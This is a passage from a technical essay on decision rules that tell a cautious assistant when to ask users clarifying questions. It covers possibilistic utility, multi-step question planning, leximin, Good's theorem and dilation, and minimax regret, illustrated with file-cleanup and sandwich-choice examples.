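The other questions all fail for the same reason. If the user answers "no" to "May I delete the drafts?", K and N remain possible. Archiving would be a disaster under N, and leaving the folder alone is worth only 0.2 under K. The assistant can still guarantee only 0.2, so asking is no better than acting now. The expected value of information was higher for this question because it included the one case in three in which the user says "yes". That case doesn't raise the ordinal score, which uses only the value after the worst answer, here "no".

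If the user answers "yes" to the last question in the table, the assistant knows that she wants something done, but it still does nothing.

These scores are correct if the assistant has to act right after the answer. But it could then ask "May I archive the drafts?" A "yes" would leave only K and a "no" only N, and either way the assistant would have an action worth 1. The plan of asking about deletion and then, if necessary, about archiving therefore scores 0.8, the same as the open question. An assistant that can only ask yes-or-no questions and looks only one question ahead misses this plan. It scores each question at 0.2, asks none of them, and remains unable to act, although two short questions would be enough to let it act.

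Some evidence against N changes the result. Suppose the user has complained about clutter before, so that N falls to 0.4 while D and K stay at 1. The best score for acting now is still 0.2, because the best action under D scores poorly under K, and vice versa. After a "no" to "May I delete the drafts?", K has possibility 1 and N remains at 0.4. Archiving is worth 1 under K, and N can lower its score only to 0.6, so archiving scores 0.6. The question therefore also scores 0.6, and the assistant asks it. The misprinted update formula would have returned N to 1 and left the score at 0.2.

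| Possibility of N | Score of "May I delete the drafts?" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 |

In the bottom row, the assistant already knows that the user wants the drafts dealt with. That knowledge alone did not let it act, but if it can ask about deletion, a single "yes" or "no" is enough.

Doubt about the other hypotheses can have a more worrying effect. In the earlier case where D has possibility 1 and K and N both have 0.6, deleting the drafts scores 0.4 and leaving the folder alone scores 0.2. A careful person would surely ask permission first, but "May I delete the drafts?" also scores 0.4. If the user says "no", K and N both rise to 1 and the assistant's best score is 0.2. Because that answer had a possibility of only 0.6, the floor lifts the result to 0.4. The question doesn't beat acting now, so the assistant deletes the drafts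 without asking. A "no" would have saved the drafts if the user wanted them, but the floor gives a lost manuscript and an untidy folder the same score of 0.4.

### Planning several questions ahead

The direct repair is to score whole plans rather than single questions. Let V₀ be the best pessimistic utility from acting now. The value of being allowed up to k questions, starting from the possibility distribution π, is

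Vₖ(π) = max(V₀(π), max over q of min(0.8, min over o of max(1 − Π(o), Vₖ₋₁(π after o))))

The agent works backwards, first scoring the situations in which it has no questions left, then those with one left, and so on. For the folder with only yes-or-no questions, V₀ and V₁ are both 0.2 and V₂ is 0.8. When K and N have possibility 0.6, the same calculation keeps the agent from deleting the drafts without asking, because asking about deletion and then about archiving scores 0.8, while deleting at once scores 0.4.

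The sequence 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 shows that an agent can stop planning too early if it follows the natural rule of stopping as soon as looking one more question ahead brings no improvement. Here it would stop at V₁, even though the values of situations it had not reached yet were still improving. With only K and N left, for instance, the value rose from 0.2 to 0.8 at that stage. Sabbadin's algorithm avoids this because it continues until the values have stopped changing for every possible state of belief, including those the agent is not in.

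Sabbadin's own example shows the same delay. A robot has to reach the bottom right corner of a small room. The corner is worth 1, the squares next to it are worth 0.5, and all the others are worth 0. The robot perceives only the walls around its current square and does not know where it starts. Sabbadin calculates the value of this starting position in rounds, each allowing one more action. The value is 0 after the first two rounds, 0.5 after the third and 0.8 after the fourth, where it stays. The best policy begins with a move downwards, after which the robot can work out more about its position from the walls around it. A robot that planned only two moves ahead would score every move 0.

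The number of questions the agent has to plan for grows with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are sixteen hypotheses that each call for a different action, any wrong action is worth 0, and inaction is worth 0.2. Even if each yes-or-no question halves the number of hypotheses, the agent needs four answers to get down to one. After three answers, two hypotheses remain, and the action that suits one is worth 0 if the other is true, so the agent does nothing. An agent that plans only three questions ahead therefore scores every plan of questions at 0.2.

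Planning this far takes a lot of computation because the agent needs a value for every distribution it might end up with. Drougard and colleagues give the exact number of possible distributions as L^S − (L − 1)^S, where L is the number of levels on the scale and S is the number of hypotheses. The folder example, with six levels and three hypotheses, has 91 distributions, but with ten hypotheses it would have about 50.7 million. Sabbadin's bound on the running time of his algorithm grows even faster, in proportion to L^(2S+1) times the number of observations times the square of the number of actions. The ordinal model is still easier in one respect, because the probabilistic model has infinitely many belief states even for a small problem.

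The worst case overstates the difficulty for an assistant that asks about fixed preferences. If all answers are truthful, each answer only removes hypotheses, and the remaining set determines the new distribution. Ten hypotheses allow at most 1,023 distributions, one for each non-empty set. Sabbadin notes that the problem is easier to solve when the agent can reach only a few states of belief, and the robot in his example can reach only eight. But the number of sets roughly doubles with each additional hypothesis, and with twenty hypotheses it exceeds a million.

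Drougard and colleagues also save effort by separating what the agent can see from what it can't. An assistant can see which files are in the folder, so it only has to assign possibilities to the user's preferences. If the folder has four possible states and there are three hypotheses about the preferences, this reduces the count from about 1.9 billion distributions to 364.

The agent can also lay out all sequences of questions and answers as a tree. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees (2012)* shows that finding the plan with the highest pessimistic utility takes time polynomial in the size of such a tree. The result depends on weak monotonicity, which means that replacing part of a plan with one at least as good never makes the whole plan worse. The agent can therefore solve each branch separately. But the tree grows quickly with the number of steps. With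 ten yes-or-no questions to choose from at each step, four steps produce 160,000 sequences of questions and answers.

A simpler way to get the agent to ask is to make it optimistic about answers while keeping it cautious about actions. Drougard and colleagues use a planning rule that does this. It values a final belief state pessimistically but assumes the best plausible observation along the way. Under this rule, "May I delete the drafts?" immediately scores 0.8, because the user might say "yes". Drougard and colleagues report that their model outperformed the probabilistic one on a robot's target recognition task with imprecise observations.

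The rule would be safe for an assistant only if the designer restricted it to questions. Deleting the drafts also produces an observation, the user's reaction, so an agent that was hopeful about every observation could delete them expecting her to be pleased. Drougard and colleagues adopt the rule for problems in which the agent runs no risk of being trapped in an unsatisfactory state, but an assistant that can delete the only copy of a file does run that risk.

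### Comparing the second-worst case

Another repair keeps the same planning horizon but makes the comparison finer. Asking "May I delete the drafts?" ties with leaving the folder alone because the rule compares only worst cases, and both options are worth 0.2 at worst. Their values differ under D and N. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0.2 under D, 0.2 under K and 1 under N. Asking, then deleting after a "yes" and leaving the folder alone after a "no", is worth 0.8 under D, 0.2 under K and 0.8 under N.

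When two plans tie on their worst value, the leximin rule compares their second-worst values. Leaving the folder alone (0.2, 0.2, 1) and asking about deletion (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) tie at 0.2, but asking has the higher second-worst value, 0.8 against 0.2. An assistant that uses leximin therefore asks about deletion even though it looks only one question ahead. If the user says "no", it compares leaving the folder alone (0.2, 1) with asking about archiving (0.8, 0.8), and asks again.

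Sabbadin, Fargier and Lang propose a simpler way to break ties, in which the agent picks the plan with the higher optimistic score. That doesn't help here because it favors inaction. Leaving the folder alone has an optimistic score of 1, because N may be true, while asking scores at most 0.8 because of the interruption.

Leximin doesn't remove the need to plan ahead, either. After a "yes" to "Should I change anything at all?", the assistant would still leave the folder alone, so asking this question yields 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, which leximin ranks below 0.2, 0.2, 1. The question is useful only because it prepares for another one, and an agent that plans only as far as the first answer can't take that benefit into account.

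When hypotheses differ in plausibility, the comparison has to include how plausible each one is as well as the outcomes. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016), in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, define such a comparison for plans with several steps. They describe each path through a plan by a list that contains 1 minus the possibility of each step, followed by the worth of the outcome. They compare two paths by the highest entry in each list, then by the next highest if those tie, and so on. They compare two plans by their worst paths, then by their second-worst paths if those tie.

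This solves the case in which the assistant deleted the drafts without asking. If it deletes them at once and K is true, the list contains a floor of 0.4 and an outcome of 0. If it asks first, the list contains the same floor and an outcome of 0.2. The basic rule compares only the floors, which are equal. The refined rule then compares 0.2 with 0, so the assistant asks before it deletes.

Comparing whole plans preserves information that the usual shortcut loses. The shortcut merges all the paths that lead to the same outcome and gives that outcome a single degree of possibility. Weng illustrates the loss with a gamble that yields the best prize with possibility 1 or, with possibility 0.1, leads to a second gamble. In the second gamble, the best prize has possibility 1 and the worst has possibility 0.5. The shortcut turns this into a simple gamble in which the worst prize has possibility 0.1,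 as if the unlikely branch led straight to it. For an assistant, the unlikely branch might be a surprising answer after which things could still go well. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that their comparison of whole plans keeps every strict preference of the basic rule and only breaks its ties.

Ben Amor and colleagues tested the refinement on random decision trees with two to seven decision stages, using 100 trees for each length. At most 82 per cent of the plans that were best under the basic rule were also best under the refined one, and the share fell as the trees got longer. The refined rule took less than a second on average even for the largest trees, which had 5,461 decision nodes. The percentages are weak evidence about assistants, because random trees differ from conversations with users, but the downward trend suggests that ties become a bigger problem when plans include more questions.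 *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes* extends the approach to processes whose rules stay the same from step to step, and provides algorithms for computing the best policies.

A drawback of this refinement is that splitting one hypothesis into two equivalent ones can change the ranking, because leximin counts cases. Such a split changed nothing under the basic rule. Suppose N is ruled out and the assistant may not ask. Deleting and archiving then tie, with one 0 and one 1 each. If a designer splits K into "archive by date" and "archive by author", and archiving is equally good under both, archiving has 0, 1, 1 and deletion has 0, 0, 1. Archiving now ranks higher, although nobody has learned anything.

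Merging equal outcomes before the comparison would prevent this but bring back the earlier problem. For the question about deletion, the two lists would shrink to 0.2, 1 for leaving the folder alone and 0.2, 0.8 for asking, so the assistant would again leave the folder alone without asking. Ben Amor and colleagues make a similar criticism of Weng's refined criterion, which they say still suffers from the drowning effect because it merges similar paths within a plan.

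### What an ordinal score can tell

An ordinal score ranks plans but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. We therefore can't subtract 0.2 from 0.8 and say the open question is worth 0.6, because the six levels of the scale are only labels. Suppose we relabel 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 as 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The order is the same, and 1 minus each level is still on the scale, so every comparison in this section comes out as before. But the result of the subtraction changes from 0.6 to 0.98.

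This limits the assistant in practice when it has two tasks and may interrupt the user only once. Suppose one question would raise the first task from 0.2 to 0.4, and another would raise the second task from 0.4 to 0.6. The gains are equal under the original labels but become 0.01 and 0.96 under the new ones, so the assistant has no basis for choosing the question with the larger gain. It can still compare complete plans, for example by scoring each plan by its worse task. Helping the first task then scores 0.4 and helping the second scores 0.2. With the new labels the scores are 0.02 and 0.01, so helping the first task still scores higher. But it scores higher because the rule prioritizes the worse task, which doesn't show that the first question does more good. Measures based on regret do subtract utilities, so they need numerical ones.

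Leximin's link to expected utility does not supply the missing quantities. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that their refined ranking always matches a ranking by expected utility, provided that the levels are replaced by numbers extremely far apart. In their example, the levels 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 1, 0.2, 0.001, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. Any numbers with large enough gaps would give the same ranking, so the size of the difference between two of these expected utilities has no meaning.

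Coarse numbers can also hide the value of information. Marinescu and Wilson (2012), in *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams*, use a textbook problem in which an oil prospector decides whether to drill and can order a seismic test first. With exact numbers, the best plan is to order the test and drill unless the result makes oil very unlikely. This plan has an expected utility of 42.75, against 20.00 for drilling without a test, so the information is worth 22.75. The paper then replaces every probability and utility with its order of magnitude. With rounding to powers of ten, testing and not testing tie. With rounding to powers of a thousand, all 128 possible policies tie, including those that ignore the test result. These values are rounded numbers rather than pure ranks, so the example does not carry over directly to possibility theory.

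## Whether a free answer can make a cautious agent worse off

In the folder example, no question scored worse than acting at once. But cautious agents that use sets of probabilities instead of degrees of possibility can lose by hearing a free and truthful answer, although it seems that an agent could always ignore an answer it has no use for. Some would pay not to hear it. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this discredits such agents. The pessimistic possibilistic rule avoids the problem, and the proof takes only a few lines.

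### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent who maximizes expected utility never loses, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, set out the proof. Let f(a, o) be the probability of answer o times the expected worth of action a after that answer. An agent that doesn't ask has to pick one action for all the answers and gets

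max over a of [sum over o of f(a, o)]

An agent that asks can pick a different action after each answer and gets

sum over o of [max over a of f(a, o)]

Let a* be the best single action. The agent can still choose a* after any answer, so the best action for answer o contributes at least f(a*, o). Summed over all answers, the total from choosing the best action after each answer is therefore at least as large as the total from always choosing a*. The difference is the expected value of information before costs, so that value is never negative.

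The theorem concerns the agent's average payoff, as judged before it hears the answer. In an example from Bradley and Steele, a fair coin selects one of two urns, one full of black marbles and the other full of white. A bet pays 3 if the marble drawn is black and loses 1 if it is white. Betting without knowing the urn is worth 1 on average, and learning the urn first is worth 1.5. Someone who learns that the coin selected the white urn will decline the bet and expect 0, which is less than before, but asking was still the better choice.

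Good's proof assumes, among other things, that the evidence is free in the strict sense that learning it doesn't change the worth of any outcome. Bradley and Steele give the example of someone deciding between reading *Murder on the Orient Express* and going for a walk. Hearing who the murderer is costs this person no money, but it makes the book less enjoyable.

A free answer can also make an agent worse off if the agent can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, describes an unmarked clock whose single hand is equally likely to point to any of four positions, numbered 1 to 4. A distant viewer can only narrow the hand down to its true position and the two next to it. She may bet on odd or even, winning 0.4 if she is right and losing 0.6 if she is wrong. If the hand points at 1, she is left with 4, 1 and 2, so she bets on even and loses. She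 loses in the same way at every other position, whereas without looking she would have declined both bets. She can't infer the true position from the three that remain, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is.

Good also assumed that the agent is certain it will update by conditionalization, that is, adopt its old probabilities conditional on the answer. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that rationality can require an agent who is unsure of this to refuse free and relevant information. Good's last assumption is that the agent has a single probability for each event and ranks actions by expected utility.

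### An answer that spreads a probability

Suppose an assistant has to prepare a report and knows that the user wants a short one with probability exactly 0.5. Writing a short report is worth 1 if she wants one and 0 if she doesn't. A safe default, such as sending her the raw notes, is worth 0.4 either way. The assistant may ask, "Is your choice the same as your colleague's?" It knows nothing about the colleague's choice except that it is independent of the user's.

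Let c be the probability that the colleague wants a short report. The assistant has no idea what c is, so its set of probabilities includes one distribution for every c from 0 to 1. If the user answers "same", the probability that she wants a short report becomes

0.5c / (0.5c + 0.5(1 − c)) = c

If she answers "different", the probability for the user becomes 1 − c. Either answer therefore spreads that probability from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this dilation. Before asking, the assistant knew the probability for the user exactly and the probability for the colleague not at all. The answer makes the first depend on the second, so the assistant no longer knows either.

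Dilation is a problem for an agent that follows gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the highest minimum expected utility across the set of distributions. Before the assistant asks, writing the short report has an expected utility of 0.5 under every distribution, so the assistant would write it. After either answer, the expected utility of writing could be as low as 0, so the assistant chooses the default instead. If it foresees this, it values asking at 0.4 and acting now at 0.5. It would give up any amount of utility less than 0.1 to avoid asking.

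If the assistant could also write a long report, it could flip a coin between the two lengths and secure 0.5 after any answer. That works only because the initial probability is exactly 0.5. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) discusses an agent that has to predict whether an event will happen, given a known probability such as one third. Predicting that it won't happen is wrong one time in three. If the agent then observes something whose connection with the event is completely unknown, the probability dilates to the whole range from 0 to 1, whatever the agent observes. Its best guarantee then comes from flipping a coin, which is wrong half the time.

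### Ignoring the answer

Grünwald and Halpern consider an agent that knows the probabilities of the outcomes but knows nothing about how these depend on what it observes. They prove that the action that was best before the observation has the lowest worst-case expected loss of any plan, including plans that respond to the observation, and conclude that the agent should ignore what it observes. They compare this to a doctor who is trying to tell flu from tuberculosis and learns the patient's address. The disease may be more common in some neighborhoods, but a doctor who doesn't know which ones would often disregard the address.

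The assistant's case differs slightly because the assistant knows the two choices are independent, but the result is the same. The table shows the expected worth of each plan for three values of c.

| Plan | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write after either answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Write only after "same" | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Write only after "different" | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
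| Use the default after either answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The best plan is to write the report whatever the user says. No plan can guarantee more than 0.5, because at c = 0.5 the answer is irrelevant. This plan is globally optimal, meaning it has the best worst case when the assistant judges whole plans before it asks. The default is locally optimal, because it has the best worst case once the assistant has heard the answer and updated. The two standards agree when the assistant uses a single probability distribution.

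*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) traces the disagreement to two different games against a bookie who wants the agent to lose. In the first, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before the agent observes anything, and ignoring the observation can be the best strategy. In the second, the bookie picks after seeing the observation, and updating on it is right. In the assistant's case, the second bookie could choose c = 0 after "same" and c = 1 after "different". The colleague's preferences don't change with the user's answer, so the first game describes the assistant's situation better, and the assistant doesn't need to fall back on the default to guard against such a choice.

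Grünwald and Halpern also prove that the two standards agree if the set of probabilities is rectangular and every observation is possible. A set is rectangular if it contains every way of combining its probabilities for the answers with its updated probabilities after each one. The assistant's set is not rectangular. The chance of a short report can be 0 after "same" or 0 after "different", but not both, because the overall chance is 0.5. Adding the missing combinations would make the set rectangular, but then the overall chance could be anything from 0 to 1. The assistant would lose its only information, that this chance is 0.5, and would use the default from the start.

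A designer might instead give the agent a uniform prior over the unknown connection between observation and outcome. Grünwald and Halpern find that such an agent at first ignores the observation, as it should, but starts to rely on it after very few cases. In their simplest example, a single earlier case in which the event and the observation occurred together raises a probability of 0.5 to about 0.57 when the observation occurs again. They show that with small samples, ignoring the observation has a better worst case than using the updated prior.

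### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Gamma-maximin leads the assistant to avoid the question even though no single distribution in its set supports doing so. Bradley and Steele explain this by comparing the agent to a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. By Good's theorem, no member who could decide alone would lose by asking. A member who is sure that c = 1 would write the report after "same" and use the default after "different", which is worth 0.7. But members don't control what the committee does after the answer. If they know that the committee will use the default either way, they all agree that it should not ask.

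Other decision rules for sets of probabilities do better. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld examined the problem for gamma-maximin and for Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, which allows any action that is best under at least one distribution in the set. Levi's rule gives up the axiom of expected utility theory that every pair of actions can be ranked. Gamma-maximin keeps that axiom but violates independence, the axiom that a preference between two gambles should not change when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Bradley and Steele use one of Seidenfeld's decision trees to show that an agent with a complete ranking will pay to avoid some information if such a mixing reverses its preference between two gambles.

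A cautious agent can prefer to avoid free information even when it has exact probabilities rather than a set of them. Ye gives an example using a risk-averse rule developed by Lara Buchak. There are three states, with probabilities of one sixth, one third and one half. A safer lottery pays 2, 1 or 0 in these states, and a riskier one pays −1, 4 or 0. With Ye's choice of risk attitude, the safer lottery scores 0.28 and the riskier one 0.14. If the agent learns that the third state is ruled out, the riskier lottery scores higher, 1.22 against 1.11. If the third state holds, both lotteries pay nothing. Finding out first whether the third state holds would therefore give the agent the same payoffs as choosing the riskier lottery, which it now ranks lower, so it prefers not to find out.

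Bradley and Steele favor a permissive rule that excludes an action only if some other action has higher expected utility under every distribution. After the user answers "same", writing could be worth anything from 0 to 1 and the default is worth 0.4, so the rule allows both. The value of asking then depends on which permitted action the assistant will pick, and Bradley and Steele consider every combination of permitted actions. If c = 1, asking could be worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.7, while acting now is worth 0.5. Neither option is clearly better, so the assistant may ask but doesn't have to.

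They prove that this holds generally. For every distribution in the set, the rule permits the action with the highest expected value after each answer. One of the possible values of asking is therefore the value Good's theorem guarantees, which is at least as high as the value of not asking. So the rule never requires the agent to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes lets the agent pay to avoid it. Bradley and Steele accept this as the best that a theory with sets of probabilities can achieve.

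If a rule only permits actions, a software designer still has to specify which permitted action the program takes. Suppose the designer adds a tie-breaker that selects the permitted action with the best worst case. The assistant can then predict that it will use the default after either answer. Asking is worth 0.4 under every distribution and acting now is worth 0.5, so even the permissive rule forbids asking.

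### Trusting the later self and keeping to a plan

*Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) proposes a different test of whether an agent values evidence. An agent passes if it treats its better-informed future self as an expert. An agent with exact probabilities does this in a straightforward sense. If it learned that its informed self would assign an event a probability of 0.7, it would assign 0.7 too.

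The same requirement fails for sets of probabilities when there is dilation. The assistant already knows that its probability will spread to the whole range whatever the user says, so to match its future self it would have to give up the exact 0.5 now, even though it has good grounds for it. Molinari therefore rejects the requirement of an exact match and defends two weaker principles of deference, Strong and Weak Total Trust. He shows that agents with sets of probabilities always defer to their informed selves in both senses, though he acknowledges that they may still pay to avoid free evidence. His argument answers the charge that such agents have no respect for evidence, but it doesn't change what the assistant would do when it can ask.

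Defenders of resolute planning do want to change the agent's behavior. They think it should choose the best overall plan before it looks and then follow that plan, even if it would choose differently after looking. A resolute assistant could ask about the colleague, write the report whatever the answer, and so keep its 0.5. Ye argues that more evidence is never worse for a resolute agent because it only adds plans to choose from.

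Ye extends this to comparisons between sources. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time can imitate one that is right 80 per cent of the time by following the stronger forecast with probability 7/8 and doing the opposite otherwise. Every pattern of behavior possible with the weaker forecast is therefore also possible with the stronger one, although someone with only the weaker forecast can't imitate the stronger.

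The opposing view, sophisticated choice, is that an agent should predict what it will later prefer and plan around that. Bradley and Steele take this view and illustrate it with Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he knows that once he hears the sirens, he won't keep to a plan of staying aboard. A designer can bind a program more easily than a person can bind a future self, by having the program store the plan and carry it out. But the program then has to write the report even though, according to its updated set, the report might be worthless. That is easy to justify in this example, since the worst case after each answer comes from choosing c separately each time. It would be harder to justify if the answer had revealed something the plan didn't allow for.

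### Derivation for the possibilistic agent

An agent that uses pessimistic utility doesn't need to choose between these views. Suppose a question is free and the user answers it truthfully. Each hypothesis h then leads to exactly one answer, so the answers sort the hypotheses into groups. Let G(o) be the group of hypotheses that lead to answer o, and let a* be the best action without asking.

1. Without asking, the agent's score is V₀ = min over all h of max(1 − π(h), u(a*, h)).
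2. If the agent asks and takes action a(o) after answer o, the plan scores min over o of [min over h in G(o) of max(1 − π(h), u(a(o), h))].
3. If a(o) = a* for every answer, step 2 takes the minimum over the same values as step 1, because the groups together contain every hypothesis once. The plan then scores exactly V₀.
4. The agent can choose the best action anew within each group. This can raise the value in brackets for a group but never lower it, so the best plan scores at least V₀.

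These steps use the degrees of possibility from before the answer, but an agent that updates on the answer and then chooses again gets the same score. Updating raises the most plausible hypotheses in the group from Π(o) to 1, which lowers their floors from 1 − Π(o) to 0. The ordinal formula for the value of a question restores those floors by taking max(1 − Π(o), V*(o)). This equals the highest value the brackets in step 2 can have for that answer. The action that scores best after the answer therefore belongs to a best plan, so the agent has no reason to regret its plan or to commit to it in advance.

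Sets of probabilities behave differently because an expected utility adds up what happens after each answer. In the colleague example, the worst case is c = 0 after "same" and c = 1 after "different". By taking each worst case separately, the assistant guards against two worst cases that can't both be true. The pessimistic score is instead the lowest value on a list, so dividing the list into groups doesn't change it.

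This protection is worth less than it may seem, because a possibility distribution can't express that the user wants a short report with probability exactly 0.5. If both wishes are fully possible, the possibilistic assistant scores writing at 0 and the default at 0.4, both before and after it asks about the colleague. Asking doesn't make it worse off because it couldn't use the 0.5 probability before asking either.

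The derivation also assumes that asking does not itself lower the score. If some action is already worth 1 under every hypothesis and an interruption limits satisfaction to 0.8, asking first reduces the score from 1 to 0.8. The answer must not make any action unavailable or lead the agent to think of new hypotheses, since either could lower the score. If the answer is mistaken, the agent may rule out the true hypothesis and choose an action that is disastrous under it.

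A free and truthful answer can still lower the agent's score. In the earlier case, the assistant was ready to delete the drafts, with a score of 0.4. A "no" to "May I delete the drafts?" would lower its best score to 0.2. It would be a mistake for the assistant to learn from such drops to avoid questions, because without asking, it would have deleted drafts that the user wanted to keep.

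## Measuring a question by the regret it removes

A worst-case score can rate a useful question as worthless, because one possible unhelpful answer cancels the benefit of all the others. It also ignores what the agent gives up by doing nothing. The minimax regret rule also considers the worst case, but it measures regret, the gap between what an action achieves and what the best available action would have achieved under the same preferences. The rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. A question's value is then the amount by which it is certain to reduce that largest regret.

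### Three steps to minimax regret

In this section, a hypothesis is either still possible or ruled out, with no degrees in between. Let H be the set of hypotheses that are still possible. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define minimax regret in three steps, which for preference hypotheses are

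PMR(a, b) = max over h in H of [u(b, h) − u(a, h)]

MR(a) = max over b of PMR(a, b)

MMR(H) = min over a of MR(a)

The pairwise maximum regret, PMR(a, b), is the most the agent could lose by choosing a instead of b if an adversary picked the user's preferences from H. The maximum regret, MR(a), is the most the agent could lose by choosing a if the adversary also picked b. The minimax regret, MMR(H), is the lowest maximum regret of any action.

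If MMR(H) is 0.3 and the agent takes the minimax-regret action, no other action would have served the user better by more than 0.3, whichever hypothesis is true. Boutilier and colleagues point out that maximum regret also limits the expected loss if someone later supplies probabilities for the hypotheses.

### What inaction forgoes

In the earlier example with a hundred states, maximin ranked a guaranteed payoff of 1 above an action that yields 1,000 in all states but one. The guaranteed payoff has a maximum regret of 999 and the other action has a maximum regret of 1, so minimax regret ranks the other action higher.

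The same thing can happen in the folder example. Suppose the assistant knows the user wants the drafts dealt with, which leaves only D (delete them) and K (archive them), but it has no permission to delete files. If D is true, the best it can do is leave the folder alone, which is worth 0.2.

| Action | Worth under D | Worth under K | Regret under D | Regret under K | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
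| Archive the drafts | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Leave the folder alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An agent using maximin leaves the folder alone because archiving could be worth 0. An agent using minimax regret archives the drafts because a wrong choice to archive would leave the user only 0.2 worse off than leaving the folder alone, whereas a wrong choice to leave it alone could leave her 0.8 worse off than archiving.

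Minimizing maximum regret does not prevent every case of paralysis. In the original example, with all three actions and all three hypotheses, deleting and archiving each have a maximum regret of 1, and leaving the folder alone has 0.8. The agent therefore leaves the folder alone, just as it did under maximin. Ruling out N (touch no files) doesn't help, because deleting still has a regret of 1 under K and archiving has a regret of 1 under D, while the regret of inaction stays below 1 as long as inaction has some value under both. An agent that minimizes maximum regret gets stuck less often than one that uses maximin, but a direct conflict between two hypotheses can still stop it, and then it has to ask.

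### What the subtraction requires

Regret is a difference between utilities, so the agent needs numerical utilities, not just a ranking of outcomes. In the table above, changing the value for mild irritation from 0.2 to 0.6 keeps every outcome in the same order. But archiving now has a maximum regret of 0.6 and leaving the folder alone has 0.4, so the assistant leaves it alone. The decision changes when the value for mild irritation passes 0.5. Under maximin, the assistant would leave the folder alone with either value.

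Boutilier and colleagues concede that a ranking would be enough if the agent knew all of it and the outcome of each choice were certain. But they want to stop asking questions long before the agent knows the whole ranking, and without numbers it can't tell whether a choice that may not be the best is nearly as good as the best one or far worse.

The numbers come from a standard gamble, a type of question that decision analysts use. The agent asks whether the user would prefer a given outcome or a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability q and the worst otherwise. If she is indifferent between an untidy folder and this gamble with q = 0.2, the untidy folder is worth 0.2. The probability q is part of the question, so the agent still doesn't need a probability for any hypothesis.

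Minimax regret doesn't require the agent to weigh doubt against satisfaction, but it does need a common unit of satisfaction to compare losses across hypotheses. Setting the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0 under every hypothesis assumes that the outcome matters as much to a user who barely cares about her drafts as to one whose career depends on them. Doubling all the utilities under one hypothesis would double its regrets and could change the agent's decision, even though the user's choices under that hypothesis would stay the same.

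### Ham or duck?

Adam and Destercke's *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A user is choosing a sandwich, and each sandwich has a grade from 0 to 10 for flavour and another for price, where a price grade of 10 means very cheap. Cheese has 5 for flavour and 9 for price, duck 10 and 0, fish 8 and 4, and ham 7 and 7. The user's value for a sandwich is a weighted average of its two grades, but the agent doesn't know the weights. Let w be the weight on flavour and 1 − w the weight on price. Each value of w from 0 to 1 is a preference hypothesis.

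The regret of a sandwich is always largest at one end of the range of weights still possible, so only the ends need checking. The table includes the weight 0.7 because duck, worth 10w, overtakes ham, worth 7, at that point.

| Sandwich | Value | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 0.7 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum before asking | Maximum after "ham" | Maximum after "duck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
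| Cheese | 9 − 4w | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Duck | 10w | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Fish | 4 + 4w | 5 | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ham | 7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Before asking, the agent recommends ham, with a minimax regret of 3. The user would lose 3 if she cared only about flavour, because she would then value duck at 10 and ham at 7. Duck is therefore ham's strongest rival, so the agent asks, "Ham or duck?"

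If she says duck, w is at least 0.7. Duck is the best sandwich throughout that range, so regret falls to 0. If she says ham, w is at most 0.7, and cheese has the lowest maximum regret, 0.8, even though she chose ham. Her answer has ruled out the users who care most about flavour, for whom cheese would have been a bad choice, while ham could still be worse than cheese by 2 if she cares only about price.

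Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, define the worst-case value of a question as the fall in minimax regret that it guarantees whatever the answer:

MI(q) = MMR(H) − max over all o of MMR(H after answer o)

For "Ham or duck?" this is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

If she said ham, a second question can remove the remaining regret. Ham and duck are now equally strong alternatives to cheese, each beating it by 0.8 at w = 0.7. If the agent asks, "Cheese or ham?", the sandwich she names will be the best of the four throughout the remaining range of w, because cheese is at least as good as ham up to w = 0.5. The agent then has no regret left, even if it knows only that the weight on flavour is between 0 and 0.5.

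### Why regret never rises

Adam and Destercke prove that truthful answers can't increase minimax regret. The proof follows the three definitions.

1. A truthful answer only removes hypotheses from H. The largest value of u(b, h) − u(a, h) over a smaller set can't be higher than before, so no pairwise regret rises.
2. The maximum regret of an action is the highest of its pairwise regrets. None of these has risen, so the maximum hasn't either.
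3. Minimax regret is the lowest of the maximum regrets, and none of those has risen.

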